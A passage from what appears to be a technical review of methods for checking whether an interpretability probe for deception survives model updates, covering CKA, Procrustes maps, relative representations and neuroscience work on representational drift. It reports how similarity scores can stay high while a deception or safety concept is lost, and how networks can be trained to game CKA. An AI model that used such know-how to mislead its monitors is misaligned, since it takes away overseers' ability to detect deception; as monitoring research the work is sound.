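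A high CKA means that difference-of-means probes for a random labelling would tend to give similar scores in both models. This is useful when we don't yet know which properties will matter. But the agreement for a particular labelling, such as deception, can differ greatly from the average. Random labellings mostly produce directions along high-variance axes, and those axes also dominate the scores. In the deleted-axis example, the deception axis contributes about one part in 10,000 of the old model's average self-agreement, so deleting it barely lowers the average. If z contains the deception labels instead of coin flips, the new model's readout is zero, and the agreement is therefore zero too.

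Harvey and colleagues suggest that comparisons using a fixed set of tasks could help test specific hypotheses. The team would need real labels for this, and with those it could also measure the frozen probe's AUC. Harvey and colleagues also derive the agreement on the worst possible task, but this can't reveal a lost concept without labels when there are more inputs than dimensions. Some labelling is then always unreadable in both models, so the worst-case agreement is zero or lower even when the team compares a model with itself.

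The framework also covers CCA. For CKA, the penalty on a readout depends on the size of its weights. If the penalty depends instead on the variance of the readout's scores, the best readout is an ordinary least-squares probe, and the average agreement gives a CCA score. In the terms of the previous section, CKA averages over patterns and CCA averages over filters.

### Outliers and groups that move together

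CKA can also fall sharply when a probe would still work. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a set of activations, left a fraction ρ of the points in place (at most half) and moved all the others by the same distance in the same direction. They proved that as the distance grows, the CKA between the original and the altered set approaches

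ρ/(1−ρ) × (|m|² / average |x|²) × √D

Here m is the mean of the points that stayed, x is an activation from the original set, and D is the participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions the activations effectively use. Because CKA subtracts the mean, moving a single point has the same effect as moving all the others the opposite way. With 1,000 inputs spread evenly over 100 dimensions, moving one typical input's activation far enough lowers the score to about 0.01, although the other 999 activations haven't changed relative to one another.

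Davari and colleagues took an image classifier's last-layer activations on 10,000 training images and moved the activations of one class away from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could classify both sets with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of a single image a large distance could also bring CKA close to 0.

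An outlier that both models share has the opposite effect. If one transcript lies far from the rest in both models, its entries dominate both tables, and the score approaches 1 however differently the models represent the other transcripts. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs. A simple check is to remove the inputs with the largest activations and see whether the score changes.

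They also trained a network to change its CKA scores while keeping its outputs nearly the same. The original network classified 85.9% of test images correctly, compared with 85.5% for a version trained to make all its layers similar according to CKA and 85.4% for one trained to make them different. They could also make the grid of layer-by-layer scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot. A developer who rewarded high CKA during training to preserve a safety property might therefore get high scores even if the property were lost.

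Davari and colleagues note that some of these transformations may not occur in many applications, and recommend using several measures rather than abandoning CKA. But it seems plausible that post-training could move a whole group of activations together. Training a model to refuse could shift the activations for harmful requests away from those for all other inputs, which would lower CKA while making harmfulness easier to detect.

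### Scores for unrelated activations

With too few inputs, CKA can be close to 1 even for two sets of random numbers. Random activations in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so each similarity table has large values on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and values near zero elsewhere. The two tables therefore look alike even if the models have nothing in common.

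Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the expected score of unrelated random activations. For N inputs and two layers that both have P dimensions, it simplifies to P/(P + N + 1):

| Number of inputs | Chance score, 4096 dimensions | Chance score, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
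| 64 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

The formula assumes that activations vary equally in all directions, so for real activations the effective number of dimensions is a better guide than the layer's width. The right value often lies between the two columns.

The standard correction removes the diagonals and adjusts the centring to match. This *debiased* CKA can range from −1 to 1 and averages about 0 for unrelated data. Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with brain scans of people looking at the same 720 pictures. Ordinary CKA was almost as high when they shuffled the scans so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one. Debiased CKA was small but positive for correctly matched scans and fell to zero after shuffling.

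*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the debiased score is still biased if researchers record only some of the neurons. The sampled neurons appear twice in each term of the denominator, which inflates it and makes the score too low. This matters less for language models because researchers can record every coordinate.

Using more inputs also reduces random variation. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between pairs of six models was stable over 500 resamples of 10,000 images each. But stable scores can still be biased, because every resample of the same size has roughly the same chance score.

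Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the pairing between the two models' inputs many times, compute the score each time, and use a high percentile of these scores as a threshold that becomes the new zero. If the threshold is 0.60, a raw score of 0.80 becomes (0.80 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.50. They also correct for searching over layers. Comparing every layer of one 32-layer model with every layer of another gives 1,024 scores, and the largest would be high by chance, so they set the threshold using the largest score from each shuffle.

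After this correction, most of the CKA evidence that larger models converge on a common representation disappeared. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the correction itself can cause this. The chance level of the largest score grows with the effective dimension of the activations, so the correction can lower some models' scores more than others'. For the LLaMA-1 models, it changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of each model alone. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend for language models kept its sign. The team can avoid this dispute by choosing its layers in advance.

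Calibration against shuffled data tests whether two models are more alike than chance, which is almost certain for a fine-tuned model and its parent. A calibrated score well above zero is therefore little evidence that the deception detector will work. A more useful reference would be the scores from earlier updates after which tests showed that the detector still worked. If those were all above 0.98 and the latest is 0.90, the change is unusually large and worth investigating, though even a score of 0.98 wouldn't establish that the detector still works.

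### Restricting CKA to safety-relevant activations

If CKA gives one concept too little weight, the team could choose inputs on which that concept accounts for more of the variance. This helps most when the choice also removes irrelevant variation. Suppose that, on a set of half honest and half deceptive transcripts, the deception axis has variance 4 and the other axis has variance 10. Deleting the deception axis now gives a CKA of 0.93 instead of 0.99995. If the transcripts are also matched for topic and length, which reduces the other axis's variance to 1, the CKA falls to 0.24.

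The team could also compare the activations along only a few directions. With one direction in each model, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the transcripts' scores along the two directions. If the team uses the old deception direction in both models, it can check whether the frozen probe still ranks the same transcripts highly, without labelling any of them. But the scores could agree because of something other than deception, such as transcript length, and squaring the correlation hides a reversed sign, so the team still needs a labelled sample to check what the scores mean.

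In the AAAI symposium paper *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models, which screen prompts for harmful content, on 2,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. In Granite Guardian, a 2-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate on 20 harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%, and the CKA between the original and fine-tuned models fell from 1.00 to 0.00. They interpret this as the destruction of the model's "safety geometry" and recommend CKA as a main indicator of a guard model's health.

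They computed CKA on the full final-layer activations for 64 safety prompts, not on the safety subspace they had extracted for other measurements. The fall to 0 therefore doesn't specifically measure a change in how the model separates harmful from harmless prompts. With so few prompts, even unrelated activations would normally score above 0, unless they varied along very few directions. The other results point to a broader failure. The distance between the average harmful and average harmless activation fell from 12.19 to 0.00, the cosine similarity with the original activations was 0.00, and every output was "ambiguous", neither a refusal nor harmful help. The simplest explanation is that the final layer was producing nearly the same activation for every prompt. That would be surprising after fewer than 200 training steps at a low learning rate, so a numerical fault is also possible. Testing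 the fine-tuned model on ordinary tasks would show whether it had lost a safety concept or stopped working altogether.

The other two models give little support for using CKA as a safety indicator. Both scored 0.83 after fine-tuning, but WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5% while LlamaGuard's rose from 5% to 15%. These rates are rough because 5% is a single prompt, and the keyword test for refusals classified 90% of the original LlamaGuard's outputs as ambiguous. The score of 0.83 is also hard to interpret because, with 64 inputs, unrelated activations would score 0.98 if they varied equally in all 4096 dimensions and 0.61 if they varied equally in only 100. Hossain and colleagues also repeated 20 harmless queries to fill 40 places in the prompt set. Any model produces the same activation each time a prompt is repeated, so the repeats create matching entries in both tables, which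 even debiased CKA would count as similarity.

The experiment would be more informative if it used several hundred distinct prompts, matched for topic and length, and reported debiased CKA alongside the correlation between the old probe's scores in the two models. For WildGuard, this could help show whether fine-tuning changed how the model represents harmfulness or only how it uses that information. Hossain and colleagues suspect the latter, because WildGuard's activations for harmful and harmless inputs were still about as well separated, relative to their spread, as before fine-tuning.

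## Aligning two activation spaces with Procrustes maps and shape distances

CKA can compare two spaces whose coordinates don't match, but it can't translate a direction from one space into the other. The team can do this with a Procrustes map, the rotation or reflection that brings one model's activations as close as possible to the other's on the same inputs. The distance that remains after this alignment, called the shape distance, is another overall score and shares some of CKA's weaknesses. The map is more useful to the team because it can help distinguish a rotation of the whole space from a rotation of the deception direction alone.

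### The best rotation

As before, the rows of X and Y hold the centered activations of the old and new models on the same N inputs. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖_F subject to QᵀQ = I. This condition allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. Expanding the square gives

‖XQ − Y‖²_F = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY)

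where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q makes that trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has the non-negative singular values σ₁, σ₂, … on its diagonal. The trace then equals the sum of σᵢzᵢᵢ, where Z = VᵀQᵀU is also orthogonal. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is largest when Z is the identity, which gives

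Q = UVᵀ

The squared distance left after alignment is ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …). A second version ignores overall scale and measures an angle θ between the two aligned sets:

cos θ = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) / (‖X‖_F × ‖Y‖_F)

This cosine, the aligned similarity, is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists the method's requirements: equal dimensions, paired examples and a linear relation between the spaces. Successive checkpoints easily meet the first two because they have the same width and can process the same transcripts. For models of different widths, researchers can pad the narrower activations with zeros or reduce both sets to the same number of principal components.

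### Which differences to ignore

Shape distances can ignore transformations other than rotation. In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) define a family of these distances, each based on the transformations it ignores. The strictest ignores only reordering of the neurons. A looser one *whitens* the activations, which rescales their principal axes to equal variance, and then aligns them by rotation. This distance ignores any invertible linear change and is closely related to CCA.

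Partial whitening lies between these options. Each centered activation matrix is multiplied by

αI + (1 − α)C^(−1/2)

where C is the covariance matrix. Setting α = 1 leaves the activations as they are, and α = 0 whitens them fully. In the earlier example with four inputs, where an update tripled the first coordinate, the aligned similarity is 0.89 without whitening and 1 with full whitening. Full whitening is often impractical, because axes with almost no variance get enormous weight and C may have no inverse, so Williams and colleagues recommend keeping α above 0.

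They prove that the result is a true distance if the allowed transformations preserve lengths and form a group, meaning that combining two of them or undoing one also gives an allowed transformation. A true distance is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Linear regression isn't the same in both directions, because predicting the new activations from the old gives a different R² from predicting the old from the new.

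Subtracting a similarity from 1 can produce distances that violate the triangle inequality. Suppose checkpoints A and B are 30° apart, B and C are 30° apart, and A and C are 60° apart. The cosines are 0.87, 0.87 and 0.50, so subtracting them from 1 gives distances of 0.13, 0.13 and 0.50. The distance from A to C is then more than the other two combined, and a clustering algorithm could group A with C because both are close to B. The angles themselves satisfy the inequality. When Williams and colleagues subtracted the average canonical correlation from 1, they found violations for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and about 10% of 100,000 pairs of image networks. Taking the arccosine of the correlation instead removed the violations, and the same step turns CKA into a true distance.

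A true distance also lets the team bound the total change over many updates. If each of twelve updates moves layer 20 by at most 2°, measured on the same inputs, the total movement is at most 24°.

To put layers or checkpoints in order along a path, we also need the distance between two points to equal the length of the shortest path between them, a condition that Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022) set in *Neural Networks as Paths Through the Space of Representations*. Without it, a rule that returns 0 for equivalent activations and 1 for all others would qualify as a distance, even though it can't show which of two checkpoints is closer to a third. They used distances that meet this condition to measure how far each layer of an image classifier had moved along the shortest path from pixels to labels, and the angle between successive steps. The same calculation could show whether successive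 updates keep moving layer 20 in one direction or partly undo each other. A two-dimensional plot of the checkpoints would be less reliable. Williams and colleagues found that two dimensions badly distorted their distances, and they needed about 20 to reproduce most of them to within 5–10%.

### The deleted concept again

In the earlier example, an update deleted a deception axis with variance 1 and kept another axis with variance 100. Dividing by the number of inputs, the only nonzero singular value of XᵀY is 100, so

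cos θ = 100 / √(101 × 100) = 0.995

which is an angle of about 5.7°. CKA was 0.99995, or 0.6° when converted to an angle. The shape distance is more sensitive because it weights each axis by its variance and not by its variance squared, but it would still be easy to overlook 5.7° when every deception probe has stopped working.

Harvey and colleagues proved that a small Procrustes distance implies a small average difference between the two models' best linear readouts. The reverse holds only when the activations have few effective dimensions. A small shape distance is therefore stronger evidence than a high CKA that readouts agree, but only on average.

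### Carrying a direction through the map

The team can use Q to test deception specifically. It fits Q on general text, multiplies the old deception direction u by Q, and compares the result with v, the deception direction estimated in the new model. In two dimensions, suppose u = (1, 0) and v = (0.77, 0.64), which is u turned by 40°. The raw cosine is 0.77. If the activations on general text also turned by 40°, then

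Q = [[0.77, 0.64], [−0.64, 0.77]]

so uQ = (0.77, 0.64), and the cosine after mapping is 1.0. Deception moved only because everything did.

The raw and mapped cosines separate three cases:

| What turned by 40° | Raw cosine | Cosine after mapping |
|---|---|---|
| The whole space, including deception | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Deception only | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Everything except deception | 1.00 | 0.77 |

In the last case, the raw cosine shows no change, although deception now has a different relation to every other concept. The mapped cosine is thus a version of the "same relations" test. The raw cosine is still needed because a frozen probe is applied to the new model's activations without any map, so a rotation shared by all concepts can make the probe less accurate.

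Published cosines often can't show whether a concept moved separately from other concepts or along with them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares each model's truth probes before and after fine-tuning. In two models, the cos
ines were 0.35 and 0.49 after fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task produces broadly harmful behaviour. After fine-tuning on personas, the cosine was 0.97. The contrast suggests that the misalignment training changed something substantial, but without a map between the activation spaces, we can't tell whether truth moved separately.

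One experiment with a vision model did refit the map during training. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) whitened the activations, fitted a rotation, and compared *displacements*, the vectors from one input's activation to another's. Over ten epochs of fine-tuning, the cosine between displacements in the original and fine-tuned models fell from 1.0 to 0.72 in the deep layers. A rotation of the whole space can't explain the fall, because they refitted the preprocessing and the rotation at every epoch.

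In the same study, the representations of separately trained language models matched more closely, at least for everyday concepts. Shang and colleagues represented a concept such as "dog" by the average activation over its examples and compared vectors such as dog minus cat. After one rotation, fitted on other inputs, the cosine between corresponding vectors averaged 0.91 across pairs of language models. The average was 0.73 for individual inputs and near zero for untrained networks. This is good evidence that a rotation can match many everyday concepts, though a concept like deception is probably harder to match.

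### Interpreting the remaining angle

An angle that remains after mapping may mean that training moved deception relative to other concepts, but noise in u and v and errors in Q also contribute to it. If both directions have a reliability of 0.70, noise alone limits the expected cosine to 0.70, so a mapped cosine of 0.68 would be close to that limit.

As controls, the team can carry the directions for sarcasm, harmfulness, formality and several other concepts through the same Q. If the remaining angles for these controls are 15° to 20°, an angle of 18° for deception is not unusual. An angle of 45° would suggest that the deception direction probably changed separately from the others, provided its estimate is no noisier than theirs. If all the angles are near 45°, either Q is poor or the space has changed in a way that no rotation can describe. The team can also compare safety-related controls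 with the others as groups, since post-training could turn all the safety-related directions together and leave the rest unchanged.

The text used to fit Q matters too, as does the scaling of the activations. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) mapped refusal directions from two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, into Falcon-Mamba, which processes text through a recurrent update instead of attention. With a rotation fitted on raw activations, the mapped directions had cosines of 0.68 and 0.35 with Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction. When they standardised each coordinate before fitting, both cosines rose to 0.998. They attribute the lower values to a few high-variance dimensions, which dominate the fit on raw activations and leave refusal poorly aligned.

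However, they fitted the map on harmful and harmless prompts, the same contrast that defines the refusal direction. A rotation fitted on such prompts will tend to align that contrast across the two spaces even if nothing else in them corresponds. That is acceptable for transferring the direction, but a test of whether refusal moved with the rest of the space should use fitting text that isn't built around refusal.

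### Maps fitted on too few inputs

A rotation in 4096 dimensions has 4096 × 4095 / 2, or about 8.4 million, free parameters, enough to align two unrelated sets of activations when there are few inputs. For example, 64 random activations are nearly perpendicular to each other and nearly equal in length, and some rotation maps any 64 perpendicular vectors of equal length onto any other 64 of that length.

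For unrelated clouds that vary equally in d directions, the expected aligned similarity is about 1 − N/(4d) if N is at most d, and it approaches 0.85√(d/N) when N is much larger. This gives the following chance scores:

| Number of inputs | Chance similarity, 4096 dimensions | Chance similarity, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

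These are higher than the corresponding chance scores for CKA, and the right value for real activations again often lies between the columns.

*Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) analyses this bias. The usual estimate makes the distance too small because Q overfits the sample. In the worst case, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of inputs, so halving it takes four times as many. Their lower and upper bounds imply that when the number of dimensions doubles, keeping the error the same takes between two and four times as many inputs. They propose an estimator that approximates the sum of the singular values using quantities that can be estimated from a sample without bias. The user can limit the remaining bias by accepting more variance, and the method also gives approximate confidence intervals.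 It improves the estimate of the distance but not Q, so it won't help the team map a direction from one space to the other.

For that, the team needs to test Q on inputs it didn't use for fitting. Unrelated clouds then have an average similarity of zero. For related clouds, on average, the similarity is too high on the fitting inputs and too low on held-out inputs, so the true value usually lies between the two estimates.

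If there are fewer inputs than dimensions, part of Q is also arbitrary. A thousand inputs span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the data don't determine how Q rotates the rest. Q therefore maps any part of the deception direction outside that span arbitrarily. Reducing the activations to a few hundred principal components avoids this, but it may discard most of a weak concept, so the team should check how much of u remains.

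Good results on held-out inputs don't guarantee that Q maps deception correctly, because high-variance directions dominate those results too. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) aligned small monolingual language models, using translated sentences as the paired inputs. The error left after rotation was spread over many dimensions, mostly outside the target's main axes. Safety concepts that account for little variance may lie in those dimensions.

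The map therefore needs testing on held-out concepts as well as held-out inputs. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fitted a linear map with an offset from 140 concept vectors to the changes they produced at a later layer. On concepts outside the fitting set, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.44 when the prediction only rescaled the original vector and 0.31 when it was the same for every concept. The 0.31 is a useful baseline because it measures how much agreement comes from a component that all the concepts share.

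Another check is to shuffle the pairing between the two models' inputs and refit the map. When Bosco and Srinivasan did this with a regression map, the cosine on held-out prompts fell from 0.95 to 0.17. They also left out each of eight harm categories in turn. On the hardest category, discrimination, the transferred harm probe had an AUC of 0.75, close to the 0.78 of Falcon-Mamba's own probe. With rotations fitted on shuffled pairs, the transferred probe did worse in all 16 tests, eight for each source model. If the team also searches for the best-matching pair of layers, it should repeat the search on the shuffled data, as with CKA.

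### Freer maps fit better but prove less

An unrestricted linear map can stretch and shear as well as rotate. It has about 16.8 million parameters in 4096 dimensions and fits any 4096 linearly independent inputs exactly. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, which reduces overfitting but doesn't preserve angles.

Zhou and colleagues compared these options across 36 pairs of languages. The rotation had a mean squared error of 0.69 on held-out sentences, compared with 0.44 for a ridge map and 0.46 for a small neural network. But when they used each mapped sentence to look up its translation, the lookup was correct 89% of the time with the rotation and 81% with the freer maps. They suggest that the freer maps reduce the error by rescaling axes, which distorts the angles that the lookup depends on. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) also found that rotation was the best of the tested methods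 for translating steering directions between models, although the translated directions scored 5.6 points lower than directions found in the target model itself.

Rotations miss real structure. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) compared a model's activations under different prompts. A rotation that could also rescale each aligned axis fitted better than a rotation alone, and unrestricted linear maps and nonlinear maps fitted better still, especially in later layers. A more flexible map may therefore be better for prediction, but its fit is weaker evidence that the two spaces are the same.

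A map W that accurately predicts the new activations will nearly always map a difference-of-means direction d close to the new model's own difference of means, because dW is the difference between the average predictions for deceptive and honest inputs. This is true for every concept, even if training changed all the angles between the concepts' directions. A rotation can predict the activations that accurately only if those angles stayed the same.

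A less constrained map can also pull unrelated directions toward the concept. Suppose the new model stretches the deception axis tenfold and leaves a second axis unchanged. The unrestricted map sends (1, 1), which is 45° from deception, to (10, 1), which is about 6° from it. Bosco and Srinivasan saw this effect in practice when their ridge map sent some random directions to vectors whose cosine with the target's refusal direction was as high as 0.515. A mapped cosine of 0.5 would therefore have been weak evidence. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) sets a similar standard for steering with mapped directions, requiring random, orthogonal and wrong-source or wrong-layer directions to each have less than half the mapped direction's effect.

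A map can predict activations poorly overall and still carry one concept well. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), a linear map carried a direction for the user's intent from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where it had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the matching direction. But the map's R² on held-out activations was negative, meaning it predicted them worse than their average would have. The paper therefore treats the result as suggestive.

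Maps less restricted than rotations also require different rules for patterns and filters. A rotation transforms difference-of-means directions and probe weights in the same way. Under an unrestricted map W, a difference of means d becomes dW, but probe weights w, written as a column, must become W⁻¹w to give the same scores. If W multiplies the second coordinate by 10, the pattern (1, 1) becomes (1, 10) and the probe (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.1), which are 79° apart. Using the wrong rule could make a concept seem lost even when the map preserves it perfectly.

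### Relative representations

The team can avoid fitting a map altogether by describing each input through its similarity to a fixed set of *anchor* inputs. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, build on a method that Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023. Every model processes the same anchors a₁, …, a_k, and each input x gets the description

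r(x) = [s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(a_k))]

where h is the activation and s is the angle between two activations. With 300 anchors, r(x) is a list of 300 angles, whatever the width of the model. Rotating all the activations or multiplying them by the same positive number leaves every angle unchanged. A probe trained on these lists in one model can therefore run on another without a fitted map or new labels, and in their tests such probes kept on average at least 85% of their performance above chance.

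Suppose an input has the activation (1, 0) and the anchors have (0, 1) and (1, 1). The input is described by its angles to the anchors, (90°, 45°), which stay the same if the new model rotates every activation by 40°. But if the new model adds (1, 0) to every activation, the angles become (45°, 27°), even though the inputs have not moved relative to one another. Subtracting each model's average activation first would remove this effect. Uneven stretching also changes the angles, and subtracting the average doesn't correct for that.

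Bakker and Louizos also join the activations from all layers into one long vector before computing the angles. They therefore don't need to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, but the result can't show where in the network a change took place. The team would have to use the single-layer version to test whether the concept of deception at layer 20 is still the same.

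Anchor coordinates can represent directions as well as inputs. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) takes difference-of-means directions from several models, expresses them in anchor coordinates and averages them. It then reconstructs the direction in a new model using only its anchor activations, so it needs no labelled examples of the concept from that model.

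The choice of anchors matters in the same way as the choice of text for fitting Q. If the anchors are ordinary web pages, deception may change an input's angle to each of them only slightly, and large differences in topic could hide that change. Bakker and Louizos draw their anchors from each task's training data, which makes it more likely that some anchors differ in the property the probe must detect.

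## What neuroscience has learned from codes that drift

Neuroscientists have encountered the team's problem in living brains. They fit a decoder, their word for a probe, to the activity of a few hundred neurons and test it on the same neurons weeks later. The decoder often does worse, even though the animal performs the same task equally well. Neuroscientists call this *representational drift*, meaning that the neural activity representing something changes gradually while behaviour stays the same.

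### Neurons that change while behaviour does not

In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) trained five mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. White or black walls at the start indicated which way to turn at the end for a reward. Once the mice had mastered the task, the researchers imaged neurons almost every day for a month in the posterior parietal cortex, a region that links sensation to action. The task depends on this region, since silencing it in a second group of mice cut accuracy from about 85% to just above chance, even weeks after learning.

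On any given day, different neurons fired at different points along the maze, and together they covered all of it. But the neurons that fired at each point changed over time. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) reported in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* that 60% of the neurons strongly tuned to a location had changed their tuning after two weeks, and 80% after a month. Driscoll's team modelled each neuron's activity from the mouse's position, running and other variables. Only about 7% of neurons kept a consistent relationship to these variables over 10 to 20 days.

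A decoder refitted each day identified the type of trial about equally well throughout the month. A decoder fitted only once did worse the further the test day was from the day it was fitted, although it stayed above chance and did better with more neurons. Driscoll and colleagues attribute its partial success to how the neurons changed. Many gained or lost a preference for one type of trial, but only 4.7% reversed it, compared with 45–50% if the neurons' identities had been shuffled. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to a decoder's score. If four lose their preference, the score drops to 6, which still has the right sign and most of its size, whereas if four reverse, it drops to 2.

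### How much a fixed readout keeps

Rule and colleagues used recordings from four of the mice to decode continuous quantities, including position. Decoders fitted and tested on the same day were off by about 47 cm in a 4.5-metre maze, compared with about 1.5 metres for guessing. The decoders again did worse on other days. But a single decoder with fixed weights, fitted to all seven to ten of a mouse's sessions, did only slightly worse than decoders fitted separately to each day, though the difference was statistically significant.

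So a nearly stable readout existed, but fitting on one day's data did not find it. Many sets of weights work equally well on a single day, and few also work on all the other days. Finding weights that did required labelled data from every session, so the result does not much help someone who has only the first day's labels.

The team also measured the direction of the drift. Activity varies from one run to the next even at the same place in the maze, and a good decoder must already tolerate that variation. Drift along these "noise" directions should therefore do less damage than drift along the directions in which activity changes with position. On an alignment scale where 0 is the average for random drift and 1 is perfect alignment with the dominant direction, the drift scored 0.36 for the noise directions and 0.15 for the position-coding ones. Random drift would rarely score above 0.07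 for the position-coding directions, so the observed drift aligned with them more than chance would predict, though less than it did with the noise directions. Rule and colleagues conclude that the drift would eventually destroy any fixed readout.

A simple learning rule that adjusted the decoder's weights after each error, by only about 10% a day overall, performed about as well as the decoder fitted to all sessions. On simulated random drift, the weights had to change by 93% a day to reach the same accuracy. However, the rule requires the mouse's true position, which is equivalent to having fresh labels.

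In other cases, drift seems to barely affect a readout. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* (2022) reports 32 days of recordings from mice exploring enclosures of different shapes. The changes over time were orthogonal to the differences between contexts, and a decoder fitted to one stretch of days still worked weeks later.

### Drift as a rotation

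If a population code rotates as a whole, every neuron's tuning can change while the relations between the things the code represents stay the same. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, report the largest test of this idea so far. They imaged more than 110,000 neurons in four cortical regions as six mice ran through a figure-8 maze, in up to 14 sessions over 47 days. The correlation between two sessions' activity averaged 0.47 for adjacent sessions and 0.12 for the most distant ones. But they also tabulated how similar the activity was at every pair of 36 positions, and the tables from different sessions had a correlation of 0.957. A Procrustes rotation raised the average correlation between sessions' activity from 0.334 to 0.979. When they shuffled the positions, the correlation after rotation was 0.497.

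This is strong evidence that the geometry survived, but weaker evidence that the brain actively preserves it. If every neuron's preferred place were reassigned at random overnight, neighbouring positions in a large population would still activate similar sets of neurons, and distant positions would activate different ones. The table of similarities would hardly change, and a rotation would align the two days well. Shuffling the positions doesn't rule this out, because it breaks up the neighbourhoods. The first three principal components also traced a similar saddle shape in all six mice, though they share no neurons.

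Peters and colleagues also found that the regions drifted together. When one region's code had changed more than its own trend predicted, the others usually had too. The correlation between these deviations averaged 0.66, and 0.49 after the researchers removed behavioural differences and left out the first three sessions. Some of this shared drift may come from outside the cortex. One microscope imaged all four regions, so poor focus in a session could affect all the recordings, and the reward moved from the left side of the maze to the right before session 11.

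### The same neurons, stable for one stimulus and not for another

Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, showed 12 mice the same two stimuli every week for five to seven weeks. One was a set of moving stripes (gratings) at various orientations, and the other was a 30-second natural movie. They measured drift in each neuron with the index

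(w − b) / (w + b)

where w is the correlation between its responses to repeats within a session and b is the correlation between sessions. If w is 0.6 and b is also 0.6, the index is 0. If b falls to 0.3, it is 0.33. Dividing by the sum helps to separate drift from ordinary unreliability, since a noisy neuron has a low w as well as a low b.

Responses to the gratings stayed stable, while responses to the movie drifted. The difference held even among the fifth of neurons that responded to both, so it can't come from sampling different cells. A neuron's drift rate therefore depends on the stimulus. The difference also remained when Marks and Goard cut the movie into short clips or ran the gratings together without pauses, although it was small or absent in a few mice.

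Even responses to gratings drift a little. In Bauer, Lewin and colleagues (2024), *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, the preferred orientation of a typical neuron changed by about 0.3° a day. Mice then wore goggles for four weeks that let them see contours of only one orientation. This experience shifted preferred orientations towards the one the mice could see, but the average size of the changes stayed about the same. After three weeks of normal vision, the original distribution of preferred orientations had largely returned.

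Stability also varies between brain regions. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* (2024) cites evidence that codes for learned movements in motor cortex and for repeated touch in whisker cortex are stable, while codes for smells drift unless the animal encounters those smells often. According to the review *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* (2017), the code in hippocampal area CA2 drifts prominently, while area CA3 largely keeps its map of space.

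### How much of the drift is real

The definition of drift assumes that the animal does and perceives the same things each time, which is hard to guarantee. Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, argue that changes in arousal and running affect activity across the whole brain and can look like drift. They found that activity also became less similar over time in part of the hippocampus whose units did not respond reliably to the images shown, so the change is unlikely to reflect how those units represented the images.

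Eye movements may also contribute to drift. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) tracked the gaze of 14 adults who viewed the same pictures in six sessions over about three weeks. Their gaze gradually narrowed and shifted. The researchers then dimmed the areas of each picture where a participant had looked least and fed the dimmed pictures to CORnet-S, an image network modelled on the visual cortex. The network's activations grew more different as the gap between sessions increased, and because its weights were frozen, only the input could have caused this. But the gap between sessions explained only about 0.1% of the variation in gaze patterns. Yuan and colleagues recorded no brain activity, so their experiment shows that changed viewing can produce something like drift, but not how much this happens in real brains.

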